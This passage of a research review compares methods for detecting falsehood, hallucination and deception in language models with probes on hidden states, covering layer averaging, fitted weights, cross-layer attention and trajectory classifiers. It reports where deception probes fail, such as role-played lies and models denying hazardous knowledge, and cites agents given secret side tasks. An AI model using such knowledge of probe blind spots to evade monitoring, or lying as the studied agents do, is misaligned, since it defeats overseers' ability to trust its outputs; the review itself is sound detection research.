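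Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh concludes that the role changes some other feature at that position, and that this feature determines the answer. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when the set-up included fine-tuning.

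A probe can predict the model's answer closely even when the answer depends little on the probe's direction. For example, the role might move the hidden state by 3 along the probe's direction and by 3 along a second, perpendicular direction. If the answer depends on the position along the second direction plus a tenth of the position along the probe's direction, the role changes the answer by 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. Removing the probe's direction reduces that change by 0.3, or 9%. But if the two positions always rise and fall together, the probe predicts the answer perfectly.

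Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The second direction could be the instruction to play a role, in which case the answer bypasses the model's representation of truth. It could also be another copy of the truth signal, as in model C, or a non-linear copy that no single direction captures. In each case, a lie-detection probe that moves towards "true" when the model plays a role will tend to miss the falsehoods that the role produces.

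Ghosh's result is compatible with the strong effects that Marks and Tegmark obtained by addition. Pushing a hidden state along a direction can change the answer even if the model can also reach that answer in other ways. The tasks also differ, since Marks and Tegmark asked for a plain verdict and gave the model no reason to answer falsely. An experiment could connect the two kinds of evidence by patching hidden states between runs with and without the role, first copying the whole state and then only its position along the truth direction. The ratio of the two effects would show how much of the information that changes the answer lies along the direction the probe reads.

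## Does combining all layers detect falsehood better than the best single layer?

A layer sweep trains a probe at every layer, and researchers usually keep one and discard the rest. A detector could instead score each statement with all the probes and combine the scores. This adds little computation, since the model computes every hidden state anyway.

The size of the gain depends on which single layer we compare the combination with. In practice, the alternative is a layer that the researcher picks before seeing the test data. The layer that scores highest on the test data is harder to beat, so a combination can easily outperform the researcher's pick without outperforming that layer.

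### Why averaging can help

Suppose m layers each score a statement for how likely it is to be false. At every layer, false statements score 1 higher on average than true ones, and the scores within each class have a variance of 1. Within each class, the scores of any two layers have a correlation of r. Averaging the m scores leaves the gap at 1 but changes the variance to:

(1 + (m − 1)r) / m

If the scores follow normal distributions, the AUROC is:

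AUROC = Φ(gap / √(2 × variance))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The variance counts twice because AUROC compares two random statements, each with its own noise.

| Correlation between layers | One layer | Average of 5 | Average of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Averaging helps only to the extent that the layers make different errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the first five layers provide most of the gain, and even infinitely many would not raise the AUROC above 0.84.

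Real layers also differ in quality. Take two layers, one with a gap of 1 and a weaker one with a gap of g. Their average is better than the stronger layer alone only if:

g > √(2(1 + r)) − 1

If two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them helps only when the weaker layer's gap between true and false statements is at least 0.73 times the stronger layer's. At a correlation of 0.9, it must be at least 0.95 times as large. Averaging in the weak layers can therefore easily make a detector worse.

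A researcher can also fit a weight for each layer. Suppose the second layer has no gap at all and the correlation is 0.5. The first layer alone has an AUROC of 0.76, and the plain average drops to 0.66. But subtracting half the second score from the first raises the AUROC to 0.79, because the second layer shares some of the first one's noise and the subtraction cancels part of it. Fisher's linear discriminant finds the best such weights:

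w = Σ⁻¹d

The vector d lists the gap at each layer, and Σ is the covariance of the layer scores within each class. The covariance-corrected mass-mean probe uses the same calculation, but on the 4,096 entries of a hidden state instead of 32 layer scores.

### The average against a layer chosen in training

In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a single layer, equally weighted layers and layers with fitted weights, using the same probes throughout. At each layer, they train a logistic probe on the output of each attention head (128 numbers per head and 32 heads per layer in Llama-3.1-8B), rather than on the hidden state, and keep the head with the highest AUROC on the training data. They repeat this on three random resamples of the training data and average the resulting logits, the probe outputs before σ turns them into probabilities. HalluTracer's score is the mean of these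 logits over all layers. The probes use the head outputs at the last token of the prompt, so the score is available before the model writes anything.

The comparison covers six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and three datasets of labelled statements, including Azaria and Mitchell's. Guo and colleagues chose the single layer with the highest signal-to-noise ratio (the gap divided by the standard deviation) on the training data. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models and multiplied by 100, so one point is 0.01 of AUROC.

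| Dataset | Layer chosen in training | Fitted Fisher weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| TrueFalse (Azaria and Mitchell) | 96.7 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| HELM | 84.4 | 88.3 | 88.5 |

The average was 0.55 to 5.15 points better than the chosen layer for all 18 pairs of model and dataset. An unstable choice of layer can't explain this, because the average was still 3.2 points better for Llama-3.1-8B on HELM, where layer 13 was chosen in all five training splits. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, a different layer was chosen in each split.

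The gain fits the variance calculation reasonably well. Guo and colleagues model each layer's score as an offset shared by all layers plus noise specific to that layer. Their estimates imply a correlation between layers of 0.37 to 0.64, depending on the model and dataset. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging 32 equally good layers would raise the signal-to-noise ratio by 39%. The measured increases were smaller, at 3% to 27%, as we would expect when the chosen layer is better than a typical one.

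They also averaged two, four and eight evenly spaced layers in three of the models. AUROC rose from two layers to eight on every dataset, and averaging all the layers did at least as well as averaging eight. It also did better than averaging either half of the network.

On a fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, HalluTracer predicted whether the model's own answer would contain a factual error, as judged by GPT-5.4. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.81. The strongest competing method was usually SIVR-PD, which learns how to combine layers. HalluTracer did better for five of the six models, but three of those five leads were smaller than the standard deviation between test splits. This part of the study does not compare HalluTracer with a single layer of the same probes.

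### Why fitted weights add almost nothing

Fisher weights are by design at least as good as equal weights on the data used to fit them. On held-out data, they were better for only 6 of the 18 pairs and were 0.08 points worse on average.

To explain this, Guo and colleagues split the layer scores into their average and the differences between layers. The differences can help in two ways. They may separate true from false statements by themselves, and they may predict some of the noise in the average, which the detector can then subtract. If R is the best possible signal-to-noise ratio divided by that of the plain average, then:

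R² = χ² + (1 − t)² / (1 − θ)

Here χ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the differences alone, relative to that of the average. θ is the share of the average's variance that the differences can predict, and t is the share of the average's gap that the subtraction also removes.

For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval2, χ is 0.72, θ is 0.47 and t is 0.45. This gives R² = 0.52 + 0.55²/0.53 ≈ 1.09, so R is only 1.04. The differences between layers carry information about truth, but subtracting the noise they predict removes 45% of the gap along with 47% of the variance. If the gap stayed intact, R would be about 1.55.

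Even this small gain is hard to achieve, because the weights have to be estimated from limited data. With 32 layers, Σ has 528 separate entries. When Guo and colleagues fitted the weights on a sixteenth of the training data, the AUROC was 0.2 to 9.2 points below that of the plain average. Simplifying the estimated covariance (shrinkage) prevented most of this loss. With the full training data, the gain over equal weights averaged only 0.24 points, even when they picked the amount of shrinkage that did best on the held-out data.

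Richer inputs didn't help much either. A classifier gained at most 0.6 points when it received, along with the average, the slope of the scores over depth, their range, their total movement up and down, and the difference between late and middle layers. Another classifier received every layer's logit, every change between neighbouring layers and six summary statistics, and was sometimes one point worse than the average alone.

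### One direction at one layer

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested averaging against the harder standard of the best layer chosen in hindsight. Their probes read the whole hidden state at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In all three datasets of paired examples, the researcher supplies both the factual and the hallucinated text, so the results don't concern the models' own errors. The direction they found on TruthfulQA failed in a pilot on a model's own answers.

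They first asked how complicated the signal is at a single layer. The mean shift is the difference-in-means direction that Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe uses. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the nine model-dataset pairs.

| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean shift only | 0.834 |
| Whole hidden state, covariance-corrected with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Whole hidden state, logistic regression without regularisation | 0.928 |
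| Whole hidden state, strongly regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| Whole hidden state with the mean shift removed | 0.499 |

Regularisation penalises large weights, which keeps a probe from fitting noise in its roughly 4,000 inputs. The covariance correction closes 73% of the gap between the first row and the best row. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent complexity in the structure comes from the difficulty of estimating a covariance in so many dimensions. A small neural network on the same hidden states always scored within 0.002 of the regularised probe.

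They also take the drop to chance in the last row as evidence that the mean shift dominates the signal. But the drop is almost mathematically guaranteed. Removing the mean shift gives both classes the same mean, so a logistic regression trained on them learns weights of zero. In the four-point example used earlier to compare probes, the true statements are at (3, 1) and (2, 2), the false ones are at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the mean shift is (2, 1). After removing that direction, only the position along (−1, 2) is left. Both classes then have one point at −1 and one at 2, so a probe can't separate them. The same would happen with any signal that a linear probe can read. The first row is more informative because it shows that the mean shift alone performs well below the best linear probe.

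### Five layers against the best one

Lee and colleagues then built LayerMix, which scores every layer by cross-validation on the training data, keeps the top five, trains a regularised logistic probe on each, and averages the five probabilities. The top five layers are usually adjacent, such as layers 17 to 21 for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA.

They compared it with single layers, with an average over all layers, and with CLAP, a small transformer that learns how to combine the layers. CLAP comes from *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025). The table shows the AUROC averaged over the three models.

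| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluEval dialogues | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Best layer in hindsight | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Five selected layers (LayerMix) | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.928 |

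(The published average for the last layer is 0.918, although its three columns average 0.916.)

LayerMix scores 0.036 higher than the last layer and 0.013 higher than the middle one. Lee and colleagues estimate that the gain over the middle layer means 15% to 20% fewer false alarms at a cut-off that catches 90% of the hallucinations. LayerMix scores 0.002 higher than the best layer chosen in hindsight, a difference that was statistically significant for six of the nine pairs. Across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, LayerMix matched or exceeded the best layer in 72 of 75 cases, nearly always by less than 0.01.

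So most of the improvement comes from avoiding a bad layer, and very little from combining good ones. Lee and colleagues make the same point, and present LayerMix mainly as a way to match the best layer's performance without knowing which layer that is. But cross-validation on the training data can also pick a single layer. They treat the layer that scores highest in cross-validation as identical to the best layer in hindsight, with an AUROC of 0.952. If that is right, a researcher who already runs a layer sweep loses only 0.002 AUROC by keeping one probe instead of combining them all.

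The gain is so small because the five layers are usually neighbours with similar hidden states, so their probes make nearly the same mistakes. If the layers were equally good, a rise from 0.952 to 0.954 would imply a correlation of about 0.97 between their scores, according to the variance calculation.

### Why the two studies disagree about using every layer

In every comparison by Guo and colleagues, averaging all the layers worked better than using a single layer chosen in training. In Lee and colleagues' data, the average was 0.008 worse than the best layer in hindsight, though slightly better than the middle layer. The different baselines explain part of the disagreement, because a layer chosen in training can't do better on the test data than the best layer in hindsight, which Guo and colleagues don't report. But they can't explain all of it. Where all five training splits agree on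 a layer, that layer is probably the best in hindsight or close to it, and the average still did better by up to 3.2 points.

The probes' input is probably more important. Unlike a hidden state, an attention head's output contains only what that head has just computed. A probe that reads one head therefore misses most of what the model has written to the residual stream so far, and averaging over 32 heads from 32 layers recovers some of it. This would also explain why the correlation between layers is only about 0.5 for heads, compared with 0.97 for hidden states, although the comparison isn't exact because the hidden-state figure covers only neighbouring layers.

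One of Guo and colleagues' controls supports this explanation. When they applied the same averaging to hidden states instead of heads in five of the models, the AUROC hardly changed on two datasets but rose by about 2 points on HELM, the dataset where averaging had helped most. A single hidden state might also do well on HELM, and comparing one with the average there would do much to settle the question.

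The all-layer average's disadvantage comes entirely from TruthfulQA and, to a lesser extent, the HaluEval dialogues. On FaithDial it was 0.004 better than the best layer and slightly better than LayerMix. The quality of the early layers could explain this difference. A probe a quarter of the way through the network had an AUROC of 0.855 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.941 and 0.934 on the other two. If all layers have the same variance, those figures correspond to gaps of 68%, 89% and 89% of the best layer's gap. At a correlation of 0.5, a layer's gap must be at least 73% of the best layer's for averaging the two to be worthwhile, so including the early layers would make the average worse on TruthfulQA but not on the others.

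The two methods also average different quantities, logits in HalluTracer and probabilities in LayerMix. This could matter because one very confident layer can dominate an average of logits, while a probability can't exceed 1. But when Guo and colleagues averaged probabilities instead, AUROC never rose by more than 0.2 points or fell by more than 0.4.

Rescaling every layer's logits to the same spread had a larger effect on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, where it lowered the AUROC by 0.2 to 1.1 points. This is probably because a probe at an uninformative layer gives logits close to zero, so it contributes little to the average until rescaling gives it the same influence as probes at good layers. An equal-weight average of raw logits therefore already gives more influence to the informative layers.

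### Attention across layers

Unlike Fisher weights, CLAP's weights depend on the statement, which could help if different kinds of error show up at different layers. CLAP takes the hidden states from all layers at the last token of the model's answer and treats them as a sequence, with one element per layer. A learned matrix first compresses each hidden state to 128 numbers. CLAP then adds an extra learned vector at the start of the sequence, and a transformer with one or two layers uses attention to combine information from the other vectors into it. A linear classifier takes the resulting vector as input. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe has about a million parameters.

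Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on answers that five models gave to trivia, search-engine and reasoning questions. Its average AUROC was 0.1 to 2.5 points higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer, depending on the model. But the last layer is a weak baseline. In Lee and colleagues' data, switching from the last layer to the middle one brought a similar gain without combining layers.

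The gain doesn't seem to require attention either. Suresh and colleagues also compressed the hidden states, joined them into one long list, and trained a linear classifier on it. For Llama-7B, this simpler classifier reached 82.7 on trivia questions and 87.0 on search questions, while CLAP reached 82.0 and 86.6. Taking the largest value of each entry over all layers did much worse, at 77.4 and 82.9, so keeping the layers separate does matter.

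Suresh and colleagues compared CLAP with a layer chosen on validation data, but only on new domains. Averaged over twenty pairs of training and test sets, CLAP's AUROC was 1.3% to 3.6% higher than the chosen layer's for four models and 1.6% lower for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. CLAP's AUROC can still be low on a new domain. It was 0.574 when they trained probes for Llama-7B on trivia questions and tested them on which country a city is in.

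In tests by Lee and colleagues, CLAP did worse than LayerMix on all nine pairs and, on average, worse than a plain probe on the middle layer. The conditions were slightly unfavourable to CLAP. They used its official code, but with three-fold cross-validation instead of five-fold, so it was trained on 67% of the data rather than 80%, and they tested it on supplied text instead of the model's own answers. Still, the result agrees with the failure of Fisher weights on small training sets, since both methods have to learn how to combine layers and need enough data to do so.

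### Combining layers to detect deception

A deception probe is meant to detect statements that the model itself treats as false, rather than factual errors in general. Its accuracy also varies by layer. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of linear probes was near 50% in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly towards the end. Averaging all the layers equally would therefore include many that contribute only noise.

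Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the earliest layers and use six, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the depth. Their training set is far larger than those in the studies above, with 163,016 conversations labelled by whether the last reply contradicts something established earlier, or sometimes a well-known fact. They compared four ways of combining the six layers:

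| Probe | How it combines the layers | Tokens it reads |
|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Averages six linear probes | One |
| MLPEnsemble | Averages six small neural networks | One |
| EFC | Joins the six hidden states, then uses their mean and covariance over tokens | The last question and reply |
| Axial | A small transformer with attention over both tokens and layers | The last question and reply |

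One test used AI agents with a secret second task. After each action, the experimenters asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested. They filled in the reply "No", then "Yes", and used the difference between the two probe scores. For the two averaging methods, the final score is:

s = mean over layers of [σ(s_l("No")) − σ(s_l("Yes"))]

On the larger models other than Kimi K3, the four probes were within 0.05 AUROC of one another. On Kimi K3, the EFC and axial probes both reached 0.98, while the average of linear probes reached 0.89 and the average of neural networks 0.94. This is the best evidence so far that reading layers jointly can be much better than averaging their scores. But the joint probes also read more tokens, which could explain their advantage. The two averages read the same hidden states, so the difference between them suggests that some of the advantage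 comes from non-linear classifiers. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare their probes with other kinds of monitor, but not with the best single layer, so their results don't show whether even simple averaging improves on it.

Averaging also assumes that every layer's score tends to be higher for falsehoods than for truths. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained deception probes for Mistral-Small-24B at two depths and tested them on kinds of lie that differed from the training data. The table gives the AUROC of their logistic probes.

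| Kind of lie | 20% of the depth | 66% of the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 |

In the third row, the two depths rank lies and honest replies in opposite orders. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, averaging them would give an AUROC of about 0.47, no better than guessing. In the last row, both depths rank the lies below the honest replies, so averaging would make the detector more consistently wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.10. Averaging cancels noise that differs between layers, but it doesn't remove an error that all the layers share.

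## Does the change from layer to layer carry information that single layers lack?

Averaging the layers' scores ignores their order, and so ignores how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. These changes might separate true statements from false ones in a way that no single layer does. For example, two statements could reach similar hidden states at layer 20 through different changes in the earlier layers, and a probe on layer 20 would struggle to tell them apart.

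### Measuring the path

A displacement is the difference between the hidden states of two successive layers, which is what the later layer added to the residual stream. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) derive several measures from displacements and name them after quantities in mechanics. The table gives their values for a path through the two-dimensional hidden states (0, 0), (3, 4), (7, 7) and (7, 5).

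| Measure | Definition | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New hidden state minus the previous one | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (0, −2) |
| Velocity | Length of the displacement | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Acceleration | Velocity minus the previous velocity | – | 0 | −3 |
| Directional curvature | Cosine between this displacement and the previous one | – | 0.96 | −0.60 |
| Kinematic curvature | Length of the change in displacement, divided by the squared velocity | – | 0.06 | 1.60 |

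The arc length is the total distance travelled, 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, while the straight-line distance from start to end is only 8.6. At step 2 the acceleration is 0 even though the path bends slightly, because only the direction changes. The name "directional curvature" is misleading because the formula gives 1 for a straight path and −1 for a full reversal, yet the paper describes a high value as an abrupt turn.

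Apart from the displacement itself, these measures do not depend on which way the path points. If the path instead runs through (0, 0), (−3, −4), (−7, −7) and (−7, −5), the numbers in the last four rows and the arc length stay the same. Suppose true statements followed the original path and false ones followed this one. A linear probe could separate them at every layer after the start, but velocity, curvature and arc length could not.

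### Tests of hand-made measures

Damirchi and colleagues tested the measures on four reasoning benchmarks. They added each candidate answer to the question, ran the text through the model, and looked for rules that would identify the right candidate from its path through the layers. They used the right answers to find these rules, which favours the measures. Even so, no measure consistently matched the accuracy of the model's own choices. Velocity did best in Llama-3.1-8B, where it was sometimes more accurate than the model, but the results for Qwen2.5-14B were less consistent.

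Measures of this kind also did poorly on the paired texts that Lee and colleagues used to develop LayerMix. Twelve numbers describing how the length of the hidden state changes with depth gave an average AUROC of 0.773, and more than 100 length ratios and cosines between neighbouring layers gave 0.798. A regularised linear probe on the best single layer reached 0.952.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested HalluShift, an existing measure defined as 1 minus the cosine between the hidden states at 60% and 85% of the depth. In Llama-3.3-70B, its AUROC was 0.43 on TruthfulQA and 0.31 on HaluBench, a collection of answers that an automated judge marked as right or wrong. An AUROC of 0.31 is far enough below chance (0.5) to suggest a real signal with the opposite sign to the one HalluShift assumes, but users can't rely on that signal unless they know its sign in advance.

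*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) applies directional curvature to next-token predictions instead of hidden states. It computes the change in the predicted probabilities from each layer to the next, and treats a strongly negative cosine between successive changes as a sign of hallucination. Suppose the probabilities of "Canberra", "Sydney" and everything else are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) at one layer, (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) at the next and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) at the third. The changes are (0.3, −0.1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.3, −0.1), with a cosine of −0.5. Here the third layer moves from the right answer, "Canberra", to the wrong one, "Sydney". But if the two names were swapped, the third layer would correct a mistake and the cosine would still be −0.5.

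### A classifier that follows the whole path

Because the hand-made measures discard direction, Damirchi and colleagues trained a classifier on the displacements themselves. Their method, Truth as a Trajectory (TaT), works as follows:

1. Add a candidate answer to the question and run the text through the language model.
2. Compute the displacement at every layer for every token.
3. Put the displacements in order, with all the layers for the first token, then all the layers for the second, and so on.
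4. Feed them one at a time to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a small neural network that updates a running memory after each item.
5. Turn the final memory z into the probability that the candidate is right, p = σ(w · z + b).

A 20-token text in a 32-layer model gives a sequence of 640 displacements of 4,096 numbers each. The LSTM has about 4.8 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on one hidden state. Running the LSTM separately added 10.5 milliseconds to the 64 milliseconds that Llama-3.1-8B took.

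The main test is whether a classifier trained on one dataset works on others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The linear probe uses the middle layer's activations at the last token of the candidate answer.

| Test dataset | Linear probe | TaT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.1% | 85.3% | +5.2 |
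| OpenBookQA (science with a supplied fact) | 78.6% | 73.6% | −5.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) | 55.5% | 96.9% | +41.4 |
| HellaSwag (how a description continues) | 70.4% | 73.9% | +3.5 |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 73.3% | 74.2% | +0.9 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 65.5% | 75.5% | +10.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 74.6% | 72.5% | −2.1 |
| StoryCloze (how a story ends) | 66.0% | 82.6% | +16.6 |
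| Average | 70.5% | 79.3% | +8.8 |

BoolQ alone accounts for 5.2 points of the 8.8-point average gain. Without it, the average gain is 4.2 points. The BoolQ result is also strange, because a classifier trained on science questions scores higher on BoolQ than the same kind of classifier trained on BoolQ itself, which scores 85.1%. Damirchi and colleagues don't explain why.

The gain doesn't depend entirely on this one result, though. The Qwen2.5-14B experiments used three datasets for training and four for testing, none of them BoolQ. TaT was 8.9 to 16.7 points more accurate than the probe on datasets it hadn't trained on. For Llama, TaT had the higher average for each of the eight training sets, leading by 0.8 points (CommonsenseQA) to 11.7 points (OpenBookQA).

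They also fine-tuned Llama on ARC-Easy with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights. The fine-tuned model was 1.4 points better than TaT on BoolQ but worse on the other five datasets in the comparison, including ARC-Easy itself. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 61.3%, compared with 73.8% for TaT and 75.6% for the linear probe. A classifier on the frozen model can therefore generalise better than fine-tuning, but here the linear probe did so too.

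Training on BoolQ gives the weakest results. TaT then averages 53.0% on the other eight datasets, compared with 50.6% for the probe. It does worse than the probe on three of them, including HellaSwag, where it scores 33.1% and the probe scores 44.2%. A likely reason is that BoolQ's only possible answers are "yes" and "no", so the classifier never learns to judge answers that contain more than that. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that datasets with richer reasoning are better for training.

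### How much of the gain comes from depth?

A poor choice of layer explains only part of the gap between TaT and the probe. Damirchi and colleagues trained linear probes on 16 layers of Llama, from the middle to the end. With ARC-Challenge as the training set, the middle layer averaged 71.0% over all nine datasets, the best layer 71.9%, and TaT 79.6%. Picking the best layer in hindsight therefore closes only about a tenth of the gap. It closes about a quarter with ARC-Easy as the training set and a fifth with OpenBookQA.

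But the probe and the LSTM differ in more than the number of layers. The LSTM also uses every token and can learn non-linear patterns. To find out which differences matter, Damirchi and colleagues removed parts of the method. The table shows the average accuracy on datasets other than the training set.

| What the classifier uses | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: middle layer, last token | 70.5% | 71.0% | 65.1% |
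| LSTM: middle layer, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% | – |
| LSTM: all layers, last token | 73.7% | 76.1% | – |
| All layers and tokens, order removed | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| TaT: all layers and tokens, in order | 79.3% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| The same LSTM with hidden states instead of displacements | 83.6% | 76.6% | 69.9% |

The third row isolates the effect of depth best, because the LSTM there receives only the last token, as the probe does. It recovers 36% of the gain when trained on ARC-Challenge and 95% when trained on ARC-Easy. These percentages estimate depth's share of the improvement, but they may overstate it because the LSTM is also a more flexible classifier than the probe.

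The second row suggests that extra tokens and a more flexible classifier don't help without input from multiple layers. However, TaT's inputs are displacements. If the single-layer version also used displacements, its input contained only what the middle layer added, whereas the linear probe's input contained everything the layers had added up to that point. An LSTM on the middle layer's full hidden states for all tokens would be a fairer comparison.

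Removing the order of the displacements lowers the score by 6.1 points with ARC-Challenge. In this version, a small network processes each displacement separately, and the classifier uses the average of the results. Damirchi and colleagues conclude that the way updates build on one another matters. But this version also hides which layer and token each displacement came from. A direction that indicates a right answer at layer 15 may mean something else at layer 30, so a classifier could need the layer number but not the sequence. Joining the displacements into one long list would help to separate the two explanations, because it would keep the layer numbers without processing the layers as a sequence.

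### Displacements contain the hidden states

Damirchi and colleagues argue that subtracting one hidden state from the next removes content that stays the same, such as the identity of a word, and leaves the process of reasoning. For any one displacement this is partly right. For the whole sequence it isn't, because displacements add up:

d(0) + d(1) + ... + d(l−1) = h(l) − h(0)

In the four-point path, the changes between layers add up to (3, 4) + (4, 3) + (0, −2) = (7, 5), which is the last hidden state minus the first. This subtraction removes only h(0), the token's embedding. The sum still contains everything the layers added about the topic, the wording and the names.

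It follows that any linear probe can be rewritten in terms of displacements. If w is its truth direction, then:

w · h(l) = w · h(0) + w · d(0) + ... + w · d(l−1)

When every text ends with the same token, the first term is a constant. An LSTM can keep running totals, so it could learn to imitate an ordinary truth probe. TaT's success therefore doesn't show that it works without using the content of hidden states.

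The last row of the ablation table supports this conclusion. With hidden states as input, the same LSTM scores 4.3 points higher than TaT after training on ARC-Challenge, 0.2 points higher after training on ARC-Easy, and 7.0 points lower after training on OpenBookQA. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that the fact supplied with each OpenBookQA question encourages a classifier to rely on wording. They may be right, but such mixed results across three training sets don't establish a general advantage for displacements.

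Their experiments on toxic language show a similar pattern. They trained on one collection of texts and tested on ToxiGen, whose hateful statements often contain no offensive words. Displacements did better than hidden states by 0.4 to 2.2 points in three models and worse by 1.2 points in the fourth. On new texts from the training collection, hidden states did better in all four models.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu come closest to directly testing differences between layers. They averaged the hidden states over each answer's tokens at several layers in the upper half of the network. One logistic probe used the differences between layers, the length of each difference, and the cosine between the two states. Another used the concatenated hidden states from nearly the same layers. The table also includes an Azaria–Mitchell style probe, which here is a logistic regression on the last token's hidden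 state at one layer. The AUROC figures are averages over 12 models.

| Probe | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between layers | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| The same kind of hidden states, joined | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| One layer, chosen by cross-validation | 0.706 | 0.879 |

On TruthfulQA, probes on the joined hidden states beat probes on the differences in all 12 models. On HaluBench, all three probes are practically tied. We would expect this because a linear probe on two hidden states can compute any weighted sum of the entries in their difference by giving each entry opposite weights in the two layers. But a probe on the difference can't recover what the two states have in common. For example, (5, 1) − (4, 1) and (1, 3) − (0, 3) are both (1, 0).

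The difference probe used layers at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, so its differences leave out everything added before the 60% point. TaT starts near the beginning and leaves out much less. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that a few late changes are especially informative, but not against using the full trajectory.

The change can also be measured along the text instead of across layers. When a model commits to a name such as "Paris", the difference between the hidden states before and after the name captures what the commitment changed. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a probe on these differences. In Llama-3.3-70B, it reached an AUROC of 1.00 on HaluEval, but a baseline that only compares the wording of right and wrong answers reached 0.98. On TruthfulQA, the probe reached 0.66, below both the wording baseline (0.69) and the single-layer probe (0.75). They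 also report 0.97 on HaluBench, which is hard to interpret because they describe the method as suitable only for supplied answers.

### Right continuations and true statements

TaT's labels mark which candidate continues a text correctly. For some science questions, this is close to marking which statement is true. In one ARC-Challenge question, a planet rotates faster after a meteorite impact, and the right answer is that its days become shorter. But the right answer is not always a true statement about the world. In one SocialIQA question, Tracy resisted Riley's attacks and didn't go home, and the right answer to what Tracy needed to do beforehand is "Find somewhere to go".

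StoryCloze is even further from factual truth, since its right answers are sensible endings to invented stories, and TaT has its second-largest lead over the probe there. A classifier that detected how well an ending fits the text could do well on StoryCloze without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark tested for a similar confusion with plausible and implausible texts, but Damirchi and colleagues didn't run such a control. Their earlier abstract referred to "geometric invariants", but in the version published in July 2026 they describe their method as capturing "structural patterns". The newer wording fits the evidence better, because an invariant should not depend so heavily on the training set.

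### Why trajectories of probe scores add so little

The results for TaT seem to conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, who found that features such as the slope and range of probe scores added at most 0.6 AUROC points to HalluTracer's plain average. In theory, a slope could help a great deal. If each statement has an offset that raises or lowers its score equally at all layers, the slope cancels it. Guo and colleagues derive how well the slope separates true from false, relative to the average, when the rest of the noise is independent at each layer:

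ratio = (ρ / √12) × √(1 + m s) × √(1 − 1/m²)

Here m is the number of layers, and s is the variance of the shared offset divided by the variance of the noise at one layer. ρ is the total change in the gap between true and false scores over the network, divided by the average gap. With 32 layers and equal variances (s = 1), the ratio exceeds 1 once ρ is above 0.60. A gap that grew steadily from 0.65 to 1.35 would meet this condition, with ρ = 0.70.

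The small gains in practice suggest that the gap is flatter than this or that the noise also drifts with depth, which would distort the slope. Guo and colleagues also tested 13 features based on how scores change between layers. They split each change into the part due to the new layer's input and the part due to switching to that layer's probe. For example, if a score rises from 1 to 3 and the old probe gives 1.5 on the new input, the input accounts for 0.5 of the rise and the new probe for 1.5. Classifiers using these features scored between 0.5 points below the plain average and 0.3 points above it. The split would be more meaningful on the residual stream, because the attention heads that Guo and colleagues used have no common set of directions.

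Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict with TaT:

| | Guo and colleagues | Damirchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input from each layer | One probe score | A displacement with thousands of entries |
| Tokens | The last token of the prompt | Every token |
| Test data | Same dataset as training | Mostly other datasets |
| Baseline | Average over all layers | One layer |
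| Labels | Statement truth | Correct continuation |

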